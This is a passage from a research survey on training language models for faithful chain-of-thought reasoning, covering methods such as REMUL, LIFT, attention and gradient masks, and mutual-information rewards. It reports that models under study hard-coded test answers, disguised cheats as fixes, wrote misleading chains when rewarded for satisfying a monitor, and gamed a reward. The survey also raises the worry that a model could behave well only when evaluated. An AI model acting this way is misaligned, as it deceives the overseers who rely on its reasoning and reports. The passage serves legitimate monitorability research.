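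This reward made answers less accurate, so REMUL adds a separate stage that fine-tunes the speaker on correct answers. This stage computes the loss only on the answer tokens, to avoid training the speaker to write any particular chain.

Sivakumaran and colleagues trained two models with about 14 billion parameters on 1,250 reasoning questions. The table averages Qwen3-14B's results over four other benchmarks. Hint use is how often the chain cites a user's suggestion when that suggestion changed the answer. The last column shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far accuracy drops when the model has to answer partway through its chain. A higher figure means the model needs more of the chain.

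| Training | Accuracy | Hint use | Need for the full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 |
| Correctness reward only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 |
| Reward for citing the hint | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 |

Training on each reward alone improved what it measured and worsened what the other measured. Training on their sum lowered accuracy and hint use. The listener score still rose slowly, but the correctness score stagnated. Separating the two stages avoided most of the conflict.

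A speaker could satisfy its listeners by stating the answer in the first few lines. If that had happened, the model could have answered correctly from the start of its chain, and the last column would have fallen. The column rose, which is evidence against this shortcut.

A model can verbalize hints more often while its answers depend less on its chain of thought. The model rewarded for citing the hint disclosed hints far more often than any other, yet it needed less of its chain to answer and was less sensitive to mistakes inserted into the chain. CST's simulator requires more than a mention of the cue, but it also rewards what the chain discloses rather than how much the answer depends on the chain.

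REMUL's gains are small. On one benchmark, its two-point gain in accuracy amounts to two or three questions out of 120. REMUL used a list of keywords to detect hint use, and Young's comparison of classifiers showed how much keyword counts can differ from a judge's verdict. When three copies of the speaker replaced the different listeners, accuracy still improved but most of the gain in hint use disappeared. Training the model on FOLIO's training questions raised its accuracy there to 83.0% but lowered hint use to 61.3%, below the untrained model's 63.0%.

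### The case for training on self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that CST and VFT belong to a much larger family. Ordinary training scores each response by itself, but some failures, such as deference to a professor, appear only when one compares responses. They therefore propose adding a term that scores related responses together:

ordinary objective + λ · E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)].

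Here y₁ and y₂ are the model's responses to two related prompts, and φ is 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they are not. The weight λ sets how much consistency counts.

The definition of consistency depends on the goal. To reduce deference to users, φ can require the same answer with and without the professor's opinion. To make chains more faithful, φ can allow different answers as long as the chain explains the difference. Turpin and colleagues' experiment suggests that the choice matters, since RL undid the effects of training for the same answer but strengthened the effects of training for an explanation.

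Pres and colleagues give two practical arguments for the approach. Checking whether two responses are consistent is often easier than writing a correct response, so a language model can do much of the judging. The checks also often don't need reference answers, which matters as developers run short of new training text.

They also note that a model can be perfectly consistent and useless, for instance by being so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. To prevent this, they suggest training for helpfulness at the same time or limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. They warn that consistency may also reduce accuracy on tasks where an answer should vary with the context. And if people judge the explanations, a model may learn to write persuasive ones, since consistency between what a model does and what it says about itself does not guarantee honesty.

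A more speculative worry is that strong pressure for consistency could lead a model to form a stable representation of itself. It might then recognize when it is being evaluated and behave well only then. Pres and colleagues accept the risk but expect that models which describe their own behaviour reliably will be easier to oversee, and that deception will be harder to sustain across many related checks.

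Their larger hope is that consistency will generalize as instruction-following did, so that training on some relations between prompts improves consistency on others. Hase and Potts's results give mixed support. Disclosure carried over to new cues and new subjects, but not between cues and generic changed questions in either direction. On dissuading cues, it barely carried over to new questions. For now, a developer would have to include training pairs for each kind of influence that matters.

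## Training the answer to depend on the chain

A model that learns to disclose cues may come to depend less on its chain, as one did in the REMUL experiments. Other training methods directly target this dependence by trying to weaken the prompt's direct influence on the answer. The prompt has this influence because the model can still read it when writing the answer.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

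Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, write P for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt affects the answer does so along the route P → C → A. A shortcut is a direct influence P → A that bypasses the chain. They ask three things of a faithful chain:

- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, here the uncertainty about the answer that remains once one has read the chain.
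- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I is mutual information, here the amount that the prompt still reveals about the answer to someone who already has the chain.
- **Necessity:** changing C changes A. Nobody can establish this from the text alone, because it takes an intervention on the chain.

Suppose the chain for the metals question argues for tin, but the model answers gallium because of the professor. The chain is incomplete, because someone who read only the chain would expect tin, while someone who had read the prompt would not. Jia and colleagues treat a hint that changes the answer but not the chain as the typical completeness failure.

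The gallium chain is harder to catch. It is sufficient because it points clearly to B, and complete because the prompt adds no further information about the answer. If the professor fixed the answer from the start, the chain isn't necessary. If he only led the model to recall gallium's melting point, the chain has all three properties and still doesn't mention him. The properties describe how the answer causally depends on the chain, but they don't guarantee that the chain mentions everything that influenced the answer.

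### A measure that ranked two models the wrong way round

To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give the chain to a separate reference model and compute the entropy of its predicted answer. For completeness and necessity, they use attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens while it processes the current one. They block the answer tokens from attending either to the prompt or to the chain, and compare the resulting answer probabilities with the normal ones:

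KL-DE = KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C))

KL-Nec = KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

KL-DE, the direct effect of the prompt, should be low, and KL-Nec should be high. Suppose a model with full attention gives gallium a probability of 90% and tin 10%, but these probabilities swap when the answer can't attend to the prompt. KL-DE is then 0.9 · ln 9 − 0.1 · ln 9, or about 1.76. If the probabilities stay the same, KL-DE is zero.

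A second pair of measures uses gradients to compute how sensitive the loss on the answer is to a tiny change in each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total sensitivity, and Grad-Nec is the chain's share.

Jia and colleagues tested the measures on Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, using only science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Four frontier models judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's chains did, compared with 54.3% of the DeepSeek model's. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures, but it scored as less faithful on KL-Nec, and that difference was statistically significant.

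A likely reason is that the prompt in these cases already contains the hinted answer, so removing the chain changes little, even if the model openly states there that it is following the hint. The standard of comparison also matters, because the judges scored verbalization, whereas KL-Nec is meant to measure dependence, and a model can score high on one and low on the other. With only two models to rank, random guessing would get the order right half the time, so the success of the other measures is modest evidence too.

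KL-DE is also less informative when a model is almost certain of its answer, as models often are after reinforcement learning, because it then rises and falls with the remaining uncertainty in a way that has little to do with shortcuts. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures. But each share is a sum over tokens, so a longer chain can raise Grad-Nec without any single step mattering more. The paper describes all its measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

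### Four changes to the policy update

A GRPO update strengthens whatever internal route led to a rewarded answer, so it reinforces a shortcut from the prompt as much as careful reasoning. Jia and colleagues change only the update. They keep sampling the same, so the model still learns from responses written under normal conditions. They also keep the rewards the same, so training needs no simulator, judge or monitor, and no reward depends on the chain's wording. A developer who keeps graders away from the chain could therefore still use these methods.

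| Method | What it changes during the update | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Update mask | Answer tokens can't attend to prompt tokens | Grows with the square of the text's length |
| Gradient mask | Attention works normally, but the learning signal can't pass from answer to prompt through it | Grows with the square of the text's length |
| CoT Gradient | Only the chain's tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's weights | Grows in proportion to length |
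| FACT | The model trains on a slightly distorted internal representation of the prompt | An additional pass through some or all layers |

The update mask sets the attention score between every answer token and every prompt token to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. This is the most direct block, but the model wrote the response without the mask, so the update evaluates it under different conditions. The gradient mask avoids this mismatch by computing attention scores as usual and then treating those between answer and prompt tokens as constants, so training cannot strengthen them.

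CoT Gradient works on the model's weight matrices. For a layer that multiplies its inputs X by weights W and adds a constant b, it computes

Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) · sg(W) + b,

where m is 1 at the chain's tokens and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and sg means "treat as constant". The output equals the ordinary XW + b. Only the first term can change W, though, so the model learns from what happens at the chain's tokens.

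FACT, short for faithfulness-adversarial CoT training, computes the small change to the prompt's representation that would harm the update most:

δ\* = ε · sign(∇L),

where L is the training loss and ε sets the size of the change. The model then trains with this distortion in place. Features of the prompt become a less reliable basis for the answer, which should favour the chain.

The two masks need a lot of memory because they don't work with the efficient attention software that normally avoids storing a full table of attention scores. Jia and colleagues could not run either mask in their mathematics experiment, where a prompt and response could together reach about 11,000 tokens. At that length, the table has about 121 million entries for each attention head in each layer.

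None of the four closes the direct route permanently, because the model has full attention again once it is deployed. Even during training, the masks block only one step of that route. The chain's tokens still attend to the prompt, so their activations can carry the professor's opinion to the answer even if their text never mentions him. In Ananthula and Kumarappan's experiments, a verdict stayed in a model's activations while its text contradicted it, so this is a real possibility.

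*CASE* (2026) combines training that strengthens the chain's effect on the answer with a mask that suppresses the direct route at inference. The paper reports that, across four datasets and three models, this improved faithfulness by an average of more than 37% over the strongest rival methods, with competitive accuracy.

### Arithmetic, code repair and mathematics

The first experiment trained Gemma3-1B on multiplication and division problems. Each prompt included a guess attributed to a Stanford professor, and the guess was right 75% of the time. A model that always copies the guess scores 75% without doing any arithmetic, and most of the trained models ended up near that score.

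With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, but its chains seldom contained the hinted number. All four interventions made the hinted number appear much more often. When the hint was wrong, CoT Gradient gave clearly higher accuracy than the other three, so it seems to have reduced the model's reliance on hints as well as making it visible in the chain.

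Counting mentions this way is generous. A model that works out a product correctly will write the hinted number whenever the hint is right, without having used the hint. Jia and colleagues therefore also changed the number, either in the prompt or in the chain, and measured how far each change shifted the answer probabilities:

(|KL_chain| − |KL_prompt|) / (|KL_chain| + |KL_prompt|)

The test changed the number by flipping its sign, doubling it or replacing it at random. A positive value means that the answer follows the chain more than the prompt. Under ordinary training, the value became increasingly negative. It stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and the two masks, and improved less consistently with FACT. This is stronger evidence than the mentions because it shows which copy of the number the answer depends on.

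In the second experiment, Gemma3-4B received faulty programs with visible tests and was rewarded for passing those tests. It could repair the program or cheat by writing a lookup table that lists the right output for each visible test. The interventions did not stop the cheating. With every method, the pass rate on visible tests soon approached 100%, while the pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32% and lookup tables became more common.

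After ordinary training, the model's chain almost never included the lookup table, and the gradient mask did no better. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT all made the table appear substantially more often, and CoT Gradient was the most stable of the three. A language-model judge, which checked for any disclosure of the strategy and not just for matching code, found that the chain almost always disclosed it when a model trained with CoT Gradient cheated. The same pattern appeared with Gemma3-12B.

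One published example shows what this disclosure looks like. The task was to write a program that checks whether a small pattern occurs in a grid, and the prompt told the model not to hard-code the tests. All four models shown hard-coded them anyway. The ordinarily trained model wrote about unhandled edge cases in its chain. The other three wrote the hard-coded lookup table in the chain, where a monitor could see it, but presented it as a corrected version of the program without admitting that it was a cheat. In this task the final answer also contains the table, so a monitor could have found it there. The disclosure would matter more in tasks where the output doesn't reveal the shortcut.

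The third experiment is the best test of whether the effect generalizes. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems without hints, either normally or with CoT Gradient, and then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems.

| | Ordinary training | CoT Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without hints | About equal | About equal |
| Following wrong hints | About equal | About equal |
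| Implicit mentions when following a hint | Fell during training | Held near 0.9 |
| Explicit mentions when following a hint | Fell during training | Stable |

CoT Gradient kept the hint visible in the chain even though the model had never trained on hints. It didn't reduce accuracy, but it also didn't make the model less likely to follow a wrong hint. If an implicit mention means what it did in the arithmetic experiment, the 0.9 figure shows that the hinted number appeared in the chain, but not that the model disclosed its source. Explicit mentions are better evidence of disclosure, and CoT Gradient kept them from declining.

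### LIFT: training on disturbed chains

Researchers can also choose training examples by intervening on the chain. An early paper, *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024), measured how changes to a chain affected the answer, then trained a small model to make its answers depend more on its reasoning. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) automate the selection of training examples.

LIFT replaces one step of a chain with a statement from the same domain that has nothing to do with the problem. The statements come from a collection of about 350,000 encyclopedic facts and simple equations. For each step, LIFT finds the most similar of 5,000 topic clusters, picks the fact in that cluster that least resembles the step, and has the model rewrite it in the step's style. The model then continues from there. The step's score is

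s = log p(a | x, c) − log p(a | x, c′),

where a is the original answer, c the original chain and c′ the disturbed one. A score of 2 means that the disturbance made the original answer about seven times less likely.

LIFT keeps disturbed chains that score between 0.5 and 8. Lower scores usually mean the model ignored or corrected the false step, and higher scores usually mean the text is incoherent. The model then trains on the continuations, with more weight on those that score higher. The inserted step gets no weight, so the model learns to continue from whatever the chain contains without learning to write irrelevant facts.

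The table compares LIFT with models fine-tuned only on correct answers. Both are tested on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and StrategyQA, which contains yes-or-no questions that combine several facts. The score is the average of s over all steps.

| Model | GSM8K: score | GSM8K: accuracy | StrategyQA: score | StrategyQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 50% → 41% | 0.07 → 0.72 | 77% → 84% |
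| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 90% → 87% | 0.09 → 0.45 | 87% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 90% → 90% | 0.03 → 0.58 | 87% → 86% |

For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, replacing a typical step made the answer 1.8 times less likely before LIFT training and 3.8 times less likely after it. Two measures that LIFT doesn't train on also improved. One replaces a step but keeps the rest of the chain, and the other cuts the chain short. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell by nine points, which is more than their error margins allow for.

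A reader, or a verifier that reads only the text, may be unable to tell whether an answer depends on its chain. In one StrategyQA example, Qwen3-4B was asked whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, an energetic kind of dance music, at a funeral. Before LIFT, it wrote that the music is upbeat, that funerals are sombre and that the two don't go together, but replacing any of these steps had no effect on its answer. After LIFT, it wrote almost the same argument, but replacing a step made its answer about 20 times less likely.

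Making the answer depend more on the chain can also lower accuracy. When Swaroop and colleagues removed the weight on correct answers, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K rose to 3.14, but its accuracy fell to 39%. A model that follows every false step depends heavily on its chain, but it can no longer notice a mistake and recover. Part of the conflict between dependence and accuracy may come from the training data. For the higher-scoring examples, LIFT as published attaches the correct answer to the disturbed chain, even when that chain now leads to a different answer. This protects accuracy but teaches the model to depart from its reasoning.

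LIFT needs one new continuation for every step of every training chain. Generating data from 1,000 questions took about 24 hours on one data-centre GPU for the larger models, and fine-tuning took about ten minutes.

### Rewarding a chain that predicts its own output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, add a term to the reward instead. In the notation used above, it estimates

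I(A; C | P),

the amount that the chain reveals about the output to someone who already has the prompt. Jia and colleagues' completeness asks how much the prompt adds to the chain, and wants that to be small. Anwar and colleagues ask how much the chain adds to the prompt, and want that to be large.

GRPO already samples a group of chains for each prompt, 16 in this case, and the estimate reuses them. For output aᵢ with chain cᵢ, it is

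log π(aᵢ | x, cᵢ) − log [average of π(aᵢ | x, cₖ) over all chains cₖ in the group].

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and an average probability of 0.1 across all the chains in the group. The estimate is log 8, or about 2.1. If every chain in the group makes the output equally likely, the estimate is zero. It cannot exceed log 16, about 2.8, because the average includes the output's own chain and so is at least a sixteenth of the probability after that chain. Training then divides the estimate by the output's length, scales it and caps it before adding it to the reward.

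The term doesn't require labels or a judge of the chain's content. But it is zero on any question the model always answers the same way, no matter how much the model relied on its reasoning. For example, a model that answers B to the metals question in all 16 samples gets no extra reward.

High mutual information also doesn't guarantee that a monitor learns what it needs. Let Y be the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Anwar and colleagues prove that

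I(A; C | P) = I(Y; C | P) + I(A; C | Y, P),

and that reading the chain can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 · I(Y; C | P)). If the chain carries 0.02 units (nats) of information about cheating, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. The reward can also grow through the other term. A chain that settles the names of a program's variables reveals a good deal about the output and nothing about cheating.

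Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on three tasks with a built-in loophole, using two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. In the Python task (MBPP), the model could hard-code the answers to two visible tests. In the mathematics task (BigMath), the checker accepted any negative number. In the third task, translating statements into Lean, any output that compiled earned the task reward, even if it was meaningless. A monitor read the chains for signs of cheating, and some models earned a reward for satisfying it.

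On the mathematics and Lean tasks, chains became misleading even when the reward depended only on the output. The models wrote what looked like real reasoning and then exploited the loophole. Rewarding them for satisfying the monitor made the chains more misleading on all three tasks. When Anwar and colleagues also added the mutual-information term, the monitor stayed much more accurate. The Python model stopped cheating, the mathematics model never started, and the Lean model still cheated, but less.

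A language model also rated how completely the final chains explained the output, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Reward | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

In mathematics, almost all the improvement came with the monitor's reward, which also made the chains more deceptive. Detailed chains can therefore be deceptive, so the drop in cheating is better evidence for the method than these ratings are.

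A model might raise the mutual information artificially by copying its answer into the chain. In a stress test, Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on science questions. With the standard prompt, 3.8% of chains contained the answer at least twice. This rose to 55.1% when the prompt said that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. One chain included the remark that a direct match "yields high MI". Anwar and colleagues consider the effect on the reward small, though the estimated mutual information was about a quarter higher in this condition than with the standard prompt. They rated only about 1% of chains as deliberate gaming. With the standard prompt, accuracy was 81.6% under the mutual-information reward, against 91.4% under a reward based on the task alone.

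### A reward for dependence that changed little

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, rewarded dependence on the chain more directly and found no measurable benefit. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a conversation between several people and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice about 13% of the time. The reward was

r = correct · (1 + 0.3 · dep),

where *correct* is 1 for the right decision and 0 otherwise, and *dep* is 1 if cutting the chain short changes the decision. A correct decision that depended on the full chain therefore earned 1.3 instead of 1.

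Training hardly changed decision quality, measured by macro-F1, which gives speaking and silence equal weight. The untrained model scored 0.536, a model trained only for correct decisions scored 0.520, and two versions trained with the dependence bonus scored 0.549 and 0.500.

A control experiment explains why dependence didn't improve either. Cutting the untrained model's chain in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, and replacing the chain with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, 40.3%. Without any reasoning, this model speaks almost every time, wrongly interrupting at 98.9% of the moments when it should stay silent. Disturbing the chain in any way pushes it back towards that habit. Much of the apparent dependence on the chain's content is therefore dependence on having a normal stretch of reasoning there, whatever it contains, and a model can earn the bonus that way.

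The 12.6 percentage point difference between the two figures is a better estimate of how much the content matters, because it measures how far half of the real chain moves decisions back towards the original ones. Mendi and Bent repeated both kinds of training with three random seeds.

| Training | Content effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Correct decisions only, three runs | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 |
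| With the dependence bonus, three runs | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 |

No trained model scored higher than the untrained one. The runs with the bonus averaged 8.4 points and those without it averaged 2.9, but the runs without it differed from each other by as much as 18 points, so the gap may be due to chance. Comparing just one run of each kind could have shown a large benefit or a loss. Many other studies of training rewards rely on single runs, so their results could also be due to chance.

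The result comes from one small model and a single-token decision, which leaves little room for a chain's content to show its influence. It does not show that the chains had no effect. A classifier reading the untrained model's activations could barely predict the decision before the reasoning began or three-quarters of the way through, but predicted it almost perfectly at the end. The training failed because the reward could not distinguish a chain's content from its format. The same problem may inflate the LIFT measure that cuts chains short, since it also has no filler control.

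### Does improving one measure improve the others?

Each of these methods optimizes its own measure of faithfulness, so a gain on one measure may do little to improve the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* by training models on one measure at a time and scoring them on the others.

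Four of the six measures edit the chain by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with filler or paraphrasing it. A fifth, CC-SHAP, compares the prompt words that influence the chain with those that influence the answer. The sixth, called parametric, makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step and checks whether the answer changes.

For each question, Sun and colleagues sampled several chains, scored them on the chosen measure, and trained the model either to imitate the best one or to prefer it to the worst. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (science) and LogiQA (logic). The gain on measure j from training on measure i is

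δ(i, j) = fⱼ(c′) − fⱼ(c),

where c and c′ are chains from before and after training.

| Training target | Tested on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| An edit to the chain | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | The other measures, OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | The other measures, LogiQA | 23 of 25 |
| An edit to the chain | A different edit, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| An edit to the chain | A different edit, LogiQA | 51 of 72 |

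If training on one measure had no systematic effect on another, about 36 of 72 cases would improve by chance. The gains between different edits on OpenBookQA are therefore not far above chance. Unlearning transferred most reliably, and Sun and colleagues recommend it as the better training target. But it is hard to apply to mathematics or code, because unlearning a number or an operator also disrupts unrelated problems.

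When models were trained to react to inserted mistakes, their paraphrasing scores fell in 8 of 12 cases. A model scores well on the paraphrasing test by keeping its answer when only the wording of its chain changes, and on the mistake test by changing its answer when a mistake is inserted. A model that becomes more sensitive to its chain in general will therefore do better on the mistake test and may do worse on the paraphrasing test.

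The average gains were also small: 0.013 for imitation and 0.020 for preference training, on measures that mostly run from −1 to 1. Combining two separately trained models sometimes produced much larger gains. Sun and colleagues merged the changes learned by two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on cutting the chain short and the other on filler. This raised the score for cutting from 0.12 to 0.38, whereas neither version alone had exceeded 0.17. But the merged model's answers were less stable under paraphrasing than the original model's.

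Some of the gains seem to have come from chains that agree better with their answers, which all of the edit-based measures reward to some extent. One question asked for a good way to improve health, given the fact that rest is good for it. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B chose a spa trip but wrote that such trips are mainly cosmetic and might not improve health. After training, it chose the same answer and argued for it from the fact about rest.

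Sun and colleagues left out cue tests because the results depend heavily on how one decides whether a chain acknowledges the cue. Their study therefore doesn't show whether training for dependence also leads a model to mention the professor. Jia and colleagues' results suggest such training can, at least when the cue is a number the model has to write down.
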